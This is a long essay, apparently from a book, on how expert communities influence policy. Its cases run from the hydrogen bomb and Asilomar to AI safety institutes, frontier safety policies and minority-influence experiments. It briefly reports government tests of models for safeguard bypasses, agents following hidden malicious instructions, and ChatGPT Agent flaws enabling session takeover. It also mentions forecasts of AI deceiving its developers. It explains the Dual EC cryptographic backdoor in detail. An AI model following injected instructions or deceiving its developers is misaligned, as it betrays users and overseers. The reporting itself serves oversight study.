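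The five AEC commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss lobbied Congress and the armed forces for one. McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946, was now among the strongest supporters of the new bomb. On 31 January 1950, Truman met the three senior officials he had asked to study the question. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes.

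Haas's theory suggests that this committee should have done well, except that experts generally were not united. It had official standing and knowledge, and the president could not check the physics himself. But Truman had little doubt about what he wanted. He thought he could not let the Soviet Union have such a weapon first, and the one technical fact that mattered to him supported the committee's opponents.

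Mixing technical and moral arguments may also have hurt the committee. An adviser who says that a weapon probably won't work and would also be immoral invites the suspicion that one judgement has influenced the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* argued in 1962 that scientists who leave the laboratory for politics think with passion like everyone else. The technical doubts also didn't last long, because in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, which the United States tested the following year.

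Following the advice might not have prevented the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on one, and Andrei Sakharov, who led much of that work, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness.

Oppenheimer's part in the dispute contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The AEC, by then under Strauss, suspended it in December 1953 on charges that included old communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing the next spring, the commissioners voted four to one to revoke the clearance, a day before it was due to expire. The majority officially based the decision on his character and associations, but other advisers could easily conclude that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

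### What separates success from failure

The table compares the five main cases on the conditions that matter most in Haas's theory.

| Case | What leaders wanted beforehand | Leading experts | Support from people in power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean, 1975–80 | Less pollution, with no agreed method | Mostly agreed | UNEP and new environment agencies | Rules on pollution from land |
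| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Disputed in both countries | Divided at first | Some officials on both sides | Strict limits on defences |
| Franck Report, 1945 | A quick end to the war | Divided | Almost none | No effect on the bomb's use |
| Civilian control, 1946 | Unsettled | Divided | McMahon and budget officials | Civilian commission |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | To stay ahead of the Soviet Union | Divided | Three of five AEC commissioners | Truman overruled them |

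Agreement among experts matters less here than Haas's theory suggests. It probably helped in the Mediterranean, but the scientists of 1946 won without it. An official post is not enough to succeed, as Oppenheimer's committee discovered. The scientists of 1946 managed without one because they could appeal to Congress and the public.

The more consistent difference is what the experts asked leaders to give up. Mediterranean governments had already agreed to act on pollution, and the experts influenced which actions they took. Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower had to give up a weapon only if the other did. By contrast, the Franck committee and most of Oppenheimer's committee asked a president to forgo an advantage over an enemy with no assurance of anything in return. This fits the view that leaders take advice when it serves their existing aims. It also fits John Ikenberry's work on post-war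 economic planning. As Haas summarises it, experts' agreement could shape policy only in areas removed from political conflict.

Experts still matter even if someone in power always has to want what they propose, because a leader can have a settled aim but not know how to reach it. Boumédiène could care about Algeria's economy without knowing whether dirty water would damage it. Timing matters for the same reason, and Franck's committee reported ten days after the main recommendation. These conditions come from five cases whose outcomes are already known, so they need testing on others before anyone uses them to predict a result.

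### Government AI institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test the most capable AI models. Both hired experts of the kind Haas describes. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the British institute's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American one. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. The American one was much smaller, with an initial budget of about $10 million.

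Companies gave the UK and US AI Safety Institutes early access to models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They looked for dangerous abilities, such as in biology or hacking, and for ways around the models' safeguards. Neither institute could stop a release, so any influence they had came from informing the people who could.

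The clearest effects so far have been on companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These findings were easy to act on because OpenAI already wanted to fix such flaws. They show that a small government team can find problems a developer has missed, though OpenAI has an interest in how well the arrangement appears to work.

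Governments were more selective about the institutes' work. In February 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. The American institute's director left that month, and the Trump administration did not send the institute's staff to an international AI summit in Paris. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

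The administration still used the staff's skills. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. That September, CAISI reported that AI agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, twelve times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority. The finding may well be correct, but the government was most willing to publicise a result that supported its existing policy.

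### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers for a shared assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers in CIFAR's neural networks programme, chaired the assessment, and 96 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025. It covered what the technology could do, what harm it might cause and how well the available safeguards worked.

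The contributors disagreed about how fast AI would advance and how serious the worst risks were, and their mandate was to summarise evidence without recommending policies. They were not an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because they had no common policy aim and disagreed on some causal beliefs. This made it easier for governments with different views to sponsor the work, but ministers still had to decide for themselves which policies to adopt.

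The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to share safety test results for the most powerful models with the government. At the Paris summit in February, Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, though for different reasons. The British government said the text did too little on global governance and national security.

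The American change of policy followed an election, and no assessment published that late could have prevented it. Britain is a fairer test of whether evidence leads to action, because its government had organised the project and had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced a bill when the second edition appeared in February 2026.

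That edition had more than 100 contributors. It reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The United States, home to most of those companies, reportedly declined to back the report.

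## Writing the first draft of rules and standards

Ministers who accept an expert assessment still need somebody to turn it into rules. An agreement to handle dangerous bacteria with care is too vague to enforce. An enforceable rule has to specify which bacteria it covers, what equipment a laboratory needs and who inspects it, and often only a few dozen people know enough to write one. Officials with a deadline usually start from whatever text they can find.

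People who write a first draft have some of the proposer's advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model, although later committees can amend the text. A critic who wants to change it has to offer other wording and show that it is practical, while the draft's supporters can point to laboratories or companies that already follow the draft. Later drafters therefore tend to argue about details and keep the categories, and they may never discuss a question that the first draft left out.

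### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped. He postponed the experiment.

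In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers put off both kinds. The scientists also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

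About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on careful technicians. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for an accident. Berg and his fellow organisers wrote a statement during the last night and presented it a few hours before everyone was due to leave. It matched each type of experiment to a level of containment and ruled out a few experiments. Some participants objected to parts of it, but nearly all of them voted for it.

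The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and used the conference statement as its starting point. The committee's draft that summer was weaker than the statement in places, and the committee rewrote it after about fifty biologists protested. The guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Anyone who took NIH money had to follow them. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private companies but never passed a bill. Cambridge, Massachusetts, based a local law on them in 1977, which saved the city much of the drafting.

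The NIH relaxed many of the restrictions within a few years, as experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were harmless. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. No known epidemic has come from this research. For common experiments, this is more likely because the danger was small than because the precautions worked, since the good record continued after the rules were relaxed.

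Critics have objected more to what the scientists left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. The historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright argue that the scientists reduced a political question about a powerful technology to a technical one about laboratory accidents, which they were best qualified to answer. The NIH committee kept the same narrow focus and did not seriously consider human gene therapy until the 1980s, after religious leaders had complained to President Carter.

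The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the new methods. A wider agenda could hardly have stopped that programme, and a meeting that tried to settle everything in three and a half days might have produced no rules at all. The organisers had good reason to begin with accidents, but nobody made sure another body took up the issues they left out.

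### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread among people, animals and plants.

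Several members of the group, including the biochemist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning, and estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody build one, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since the body breaks these down slowly and they could make useful drugs.

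In 2025 researchers and officials discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. These steps do not bind any laboratory, and at the start of 2026 the response still consisted mainly of meetings and advice.

Berg's group had asked colleagues to give up experiments they could have done that year. Adamala's group asked them not to start something nobody can do yet, which is much easier to accept. The wide support is therefore weak evidence that scientists would hold back once they were close to making a mirror cell. Any binding rule will also need to define where work must stop. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would be very useful for making drugs but also a large step towards a living mirror cell. Whoever first writes a definition that laboratories can work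 with will probably settle much of the argument over where to stop.

### The NSA and two encryption standards

Few people could write an encryption standard in the 1970s, because most experts on codes worked in secret for governments. The US National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals in 1973 and received nothing suitable. After a second request, IBM submitted a cipher, and the Bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, to evaluate it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a federal standard in 1977, and banks around the world soon used it too.

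A *key* is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips that each tried a million keys a second. They thought it would cost about $20 million. It would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key, 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, and less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key.

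Officials at the time thought this cost estimate was far too low. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

Outsiders also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to scramble data, and many suspected a hidden flaw because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the differences spread. DES resisted it surprisingly well, and most changes to the tables made the cipher weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it, but had kept quiet at the NSA's request. According to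 the NSA's history, the agency helped to strengthen the tables, while Coppersmith gives IBM more of the credit.

Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that software uses to make cryptographic keys, turned out very differently. The NSA promoted it, and in 2006 the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it as one of four approved generators.

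Dual EC keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. Calculating *sP* from *s* is easy, since it means adding *P* to itself *s* times, but finding *s* from *sP* is practically impossible. At each step, the generator releases most of the digits of *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. The person who chose the points could know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by *d* would then give *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and all later output.

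Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this publicly in August 2007. Nobody has proved that the NSA knew *d*, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion. NIST then advised against using Dual EC, and withdrew it in April 2014. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the point *Q*, so somebody else could probably exploit a weakness that only the NSA was supposed to be able to use.

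The NSA's experts helped protect DES against an attack unknown to the public, weakened it against anyone rich enough to try every key, and later promoted Dual EC, a random number generator whose output they may have been able to predict. An outside reviewer could judge the DES key length in 1977 with simple arithmetic. The S-boxes in DES and the points in Dual EC were harder to assess, because both were unexplained numbers that an agency with secret knowledge had approved.

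Requiring the authors to pick the numbers by a public random procedure would have exposed the problem in Dual EC. The generator works equally well with points chosen this way, so the NSA would have lost nothing legitimate by agreeing. But the same requirement would have damaged DES, because random S-box tables are much weaker against differential cryptanalysis. The S-boxes needed review by independent cryptographers who could see the design criteria, check that the tables met them and keep the attack secret. A reviewer should therefore ask what would be lost by choosing the numbers at random. The authors have no good reason to refuse if nothing would be lost, but if they say that random numbers would weaken security, somebody independent has to verify the claim.

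Standards bodies also have to act on what reviewers find. In a 2005 patent application, two people at Certicom, a Canadian firm that took part in the standards work, described the possible back door in Dual EC, and NIST published the standard anyway. Dual EC was also far slower than the alternatives, which should have made a committee ask why it was there. NIST had used an open competition to replace DES. Experts from many countries tried to break fifteen rival ciphers, and in 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design. Such a competition addresses part of the question that Romer and Rosenthal left open, because it is much harder for one author to slip in an unexplained clause when there are fifteen drafts and many qualified critics.

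### Frontier safety policies and their path into law

A *frontier safety policy* is a company's written rule linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a small group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, who later worked at the American AI institute. Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter helped with the framing.

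METR wanted each company to state which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, what protections it would need, how it would test for the danger, how it would respond and how outsiders could check. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works. If it could not prevent misuse, it would withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would stop developing models with that ability until it could.

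The plan was meant to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found a danger. The plan therefore depended on accurate tests, and METR admitted that the science was very new. METR also suggested that a company might continue despite a danger if competitors were pressing ahead recklessly and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. In that case, METR said, the company should tell its staff, board and government that its work was no longer safe.

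METR expected voluntary promises to be inadequate. It did not write the plan for legislators, but it hoped that regulators would later start from the companies' practices and hire the people who had carried them out.

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy, a week before METR published its explanation, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which drew partly on the P1–P4 scale of 1976. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It had not yet defined level 4 or above, but promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

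OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would write such policies, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six companies that had made the Seoul promise but published no framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

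The EU's AI Act placed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models from August 2025, but left most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write it. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners could comment, but the chairs controlled the text. They had about six weeks to produce a first draft, and finished the final code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused, but signing gives them an accepted way to show that they obey the Act.

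In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing AI models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on risky releases, but the governor negotiated a final version that dropped the ban and drew heavily on the text of California's law.

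The table follows five clauses into law, using METR's count of company policies and the legal provisions that it matched to them.

| Clause | Policies with it, of 12 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Companies define levels of risk | Companies describe their thresholds |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Adequate protection throughout a model's life | Companies describe their security |
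| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Safeguards that withstand attack | Companies describe their safeguards |
| No release without adequate safeguards | 9 | Release only if the risk is acceptable | Companies describe how they review risk before release |
| No further development without adequate safeguards | 8 | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | No matching clause |

The thresholds and safeguards remained largely intact, but the promise to stop became weaker. A company can comply with SB 53 using a framework that never requires it to stop. The European code keeps the requirement to stop, but each company sets its own risk levels, so the requirement's effect depends on how strictly the Commission supervises the companies.

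METR shows that the laws resemble the policies, which does not prove that one caused the other. Governments already wanted testing and security, and seven American companies had promised both at the White House in July 2023, two months before the first policy. METR and Anthropic also stand to benefit if people believe their idea spread. The policies probably had the most influence on the laws' structure. A legislator in 2022 might well have required companies to test their models, but would have been much less likely to ask each company to publish a framework with capability thresholds.

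### How Anthropic's pledge to pause disappeared

Anthropic had loosened its policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each new level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in clearly separated groups.

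The exception for reckless competitors also grew. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change through the policy's footnotes. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

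In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general pledge to pause. Karnofsky, who had helped frame METR's original proposal, led the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor that has one, or soon will, can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

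Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the protection that higher levels might require, such as security against the most capable states, was beyond any single company.

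This argument about competition is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when METR discussed it and proposed an exception. By 2026 the pledge had become more likely to require a sacrifice. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any company that judges itself by its own rules has a similar incentive.

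People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Its first announcement said that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, and *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, used almost the same words. The 2023 policy itself was firmer and put the commitment in bold type. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to see the change as more honest than leaving in place a promise that the company would not keep. They also criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was binding, and worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This worry is serious because so many of those policies followed Anthropic's.

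Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised that its protections would remain at least as strong. It also began publishing a risk report every three to six months. The old policy did change what the company built, because Anthropic had added filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its level 3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. A voluntary policy can give staff a target and a deadline when following it is only moderately demanding, as Anthropic says its policy did. It is much less reliable when following it would mean falling behind competitors, because the company that made the promise can also rewrite it. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February.

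California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but it did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents, and the law lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and give reasons.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a law and described voluntary steps towards them. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research, according to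 Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

So a company can slow down without a written promise, and it can drop a promise if slowing down seems too damaging. But competitors and governments cannot plan around a delay that depends on one company's judgement. Amodei now wants regulators to have the power to block the training and release of models whose risks they find unacceptable. That would restore the clause that SB 53 left out, and regulators rather than the company would decide when to apply it.

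## How a persistent minority changes the view of a larger group

Experts who disagree with their institution's policy often have no research budget or draft rule to offer, so they can only keep making their case to colleagues who outnumber them. A *committed minority* is a small part of a group that holds one position and does not yield to the majority, such as three engineers in a department of thirty who oppose a launch at every meeting. Psychologists have tested how much such a minority can change a group's views, and physicists and economists have modeled the process.

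### Blue slides and green answers

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six and asked each person to name the colour. Everyone had first taken a colour test, so nobody could attribute another person's answers to poor eyesight. Two of the six were confederates secretly working for the experimenters. In some groups they called every slide green, and in others only two thirds of them. A 1976 version added groups in which four of the six were confederates. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives the share of "green" answers from the real participants.

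| Confederates' answers | Two of six, 1969 | Two of six, 1976 | Four of six, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% | 40.16% |
| Sometimes "green" | 1.25% | 0.75% | 12.07% |
| No confederates | 0.25% | 1.22% | 1.22% |

A minority had almost no effect unless it was consistent, and even then the effect was small. According to *Minority Influence*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, only 32% of participants said "green" at least once when the minority was consistent.

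Moscovici was more interested in what people thought after the group session. When participants later judged colours between blue and green on their own, those who had heard the consistent minority called more of them green than those who had not. The effect was strongest among people who had not gone along with the minority in the group. He concluded that a majority makes people comply in public, while a minority can change their minds in private. People who disagree with a majority wonder why they differ from everyone else, but a persistent minority leads them to reconsider the colour itself.

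Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, admitted that participants might simply have picked up the word "green". So they asked about afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after looking at something coloured. The afterimage is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. Students who thought the confederate was in a small minority reported afterimages closer to red-purple, although they seldom called the slides green.

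Other psychologists repeated the experiment and got the same shift when the confederate represented a majority. Robin Martin then found that a purer blue slide moved the afterimages in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that a strange answer made people look more closely at a slide that contained some green light.

A weaker version of Moscovici's claim has better support. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier synthesis of 97 experiments on minority influence. According to Butera and colleagues' summary of that synthesis, minorities generally changed private or indirectly measured opinions more than public ones, but majorities changed private opinions too. Dissenting experts may therefore have more support than a public vote shows, though private agreement alone will not stop an institution from going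 ahead.

Persistence can also backfire. In experiments on political issues, minorities that took an absolute line on every point usually got fewer people to agree openly than those that softened some of their wording, and those that seemed dogmatic sometimes pushed people further away. In another study, confederates who varied their answer with the slide's brightness were more persuasive than those who always said "green". Consistency seems to help when people see it as considered judgement rather than a refusal to think.

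A minority can also lose influence when the majority has an easy way to explain why the minority is wrong. In one study, participants judged the lengths of lines, and the minority affected their later judgements but not their public answers. When the experimenters first told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority lost that influence, while the majority became more persuasive. An institution that attributes its critics' objections to pessimism may weaken their influence in the same way.

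### How large a minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used a task with no correct answer. The researchers recruited 194 people online for ten separate groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Each player won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know the size of the group, but every group soon settled on one name.

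The confederates in each group then switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it. In the five groups where they made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. Two matched groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the other players adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

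The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. This is good evidence for a tipping point in this game, but ten groups are too few to locate it precisely. The players had also only just created the convention they abandoned.

The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from a computer model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Everyone begins with opinion B except a committed minority, who hold A and never change. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener, choosing one at random if they hold both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop any other. Otherwise, the listener adds it to the one they have.

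In this model, if the minority makes up more than 9.8% of a large group, the time it needs to convert everyone grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below that threshold, the time grows exponentially. In *Minority Rules*, a 2011 press release from the university RPI, Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, compared the time needed below the threshold to the age of the universe. The comparison does not apply to a committee of ten, where a few lucky meetings could be enough to convert everyone.

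The model has a much lower threshold than the experiment because people in the model change their minds more easily. Suppose 10% of a group is committed to a new name and everyone else uses the old one. In the model, hearing the new name twice in a row can make a person drop the old one, and the chance that the next two names a person hears both come from the minority is 1 in 100.

Centola's players were harder to convert. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of their choices by assuming that each player remembered roughly the last twelve names and used the most common one. Such a player would have to see the new name at least seven times in twelve before switching to it. The chance of that is about 1 in 20,000 with a committed minority of 10%, and about 1 in 70 with a minority of 25%. In simulations with this rule, the threshold was about 24%.

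The threshold varies widely with a model's assumptions. In Centola's simulations, it rose to about 40% when people remembered the last hundred names, and fell below 10% when the new name paid twice as much as the old one. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the threshold at about 7% if only the listener changes opinion. In *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, it ranges from 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others. In a simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where people met in groups instead of pairs, one committed person among 327 sometimes converted everyone.

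None of these figures is a target for a real campaign. Xie and colleagues note that the American civil rights movement began shortly after the Black share of the population passed 10%, but that share had been above 10% throughout the nineteenth century. A demographic group is also not the same as a committed minority. Centola made a similar leap when he told Research Live's *Tip the balance* that "only a few more people" could be enough to eliminate sexism from office culture. In his own paper, however, he warns that 25% is not a universal value.

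### Who listens to whom

The size of a minority matters so much in Centola's experiment because any player is equally likely to meet any other. In an institution, people pay much more attention to some colleagues than to others. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to.

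*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives an example with three people. Suppose a director, her deputy and an engineer are estimating the chance that a test will fail. The director gives equal weight to the other two. The deputy listens only to the director, and the engineer listens only to the deputy. The engineer's initial estimate is 60%, while the other two start at 10%.

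| Round | Director | Deputy | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A plain average of the first estimates would be about 27%. If the director had started at 60% and the engineer at 10%, the three would have settled on 30%. One person in three is worried in each case, but the director's estimate carries twice the weight of the engineer's.

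A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, with each listener's influence multiplied by the share of attention they give that person. The engineer gets half of the director's attention, so he has half of her influence. The director gets all of the deputy's attention, so they have equal influence. The three people's influence must add up to 1, so the director and the deputy each have 2/5 and the engineer has 1/5. The director has this much influence with only one listener because that listener is influential.

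If the engineer ignores the deputy and stays at 60%, the other two eventually move to 60%, even if he is wrong. The model exaggerates the power of persistence here because nobody in it ever stops listening to him. The experiments on dogmatic minorities suggest that real colleagues might stop listening.

Golub and Jackson also show that this kind of averaging makes a group's shared opinion approach the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. They assume that people's first estimates are independent and correct on average, so individual errors would cancel out in a plain average. Suppose one professor keeps a fifth of all the influence however many researchers join her field. If her first estimate is 50 points too high, the field's shared estimate will end up about 10 points too high.

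The same problem arises when everybody gives at least a minimum share of attention to the same few people. Someone who knows far more than the rest still deserves more weight, at least in a small group. But a field should not treat agreement among its members as independent confirmation if they all learned their view from the same few people. Researchers have examined that danger in more detail using network models of scientific error.

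DeGroot's model also assumes that everyone has an opinion from the start, which is rarely true of a new technology. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues let most people begin with no opinion. A person's influence is then roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the subject through them. A 2016 draft of the paper describes networks in which the final opinion can depend on one person's information. Mark Oliphant was in this kind of position in 1941, when he alerted Ernest Lawrence to the British work on the bomb.

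### Laboratories, committees and companies

Unlike choosing a name for a photograph, deciding whether to release a dangerous product may involve high stakes, a hierarchy and a right answer. Moscovici's slides had a right answer, but the minority gave the wrong one and had no special knowledge. Wood and colleagues point out that researchers often define minorities as people without special competence or status, which excludes experts. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) propose a theory that can include experts, in which influence is the product of the strength, closeness and number of the people exerting it. High standing could therefore make up for small numbers.

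Experts have a further advantage when they can prove their point. In the 1980s, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one person with the right answer to a mathematical problem could usually convince a group, because the others could follow the proof. The Frisch–Peierls calculation was similarly persuasive because other physicists could check it. A forecast that a future AI system will deceive its developers is much harder to prove, so its supporters have to rely more on trust and persistence.

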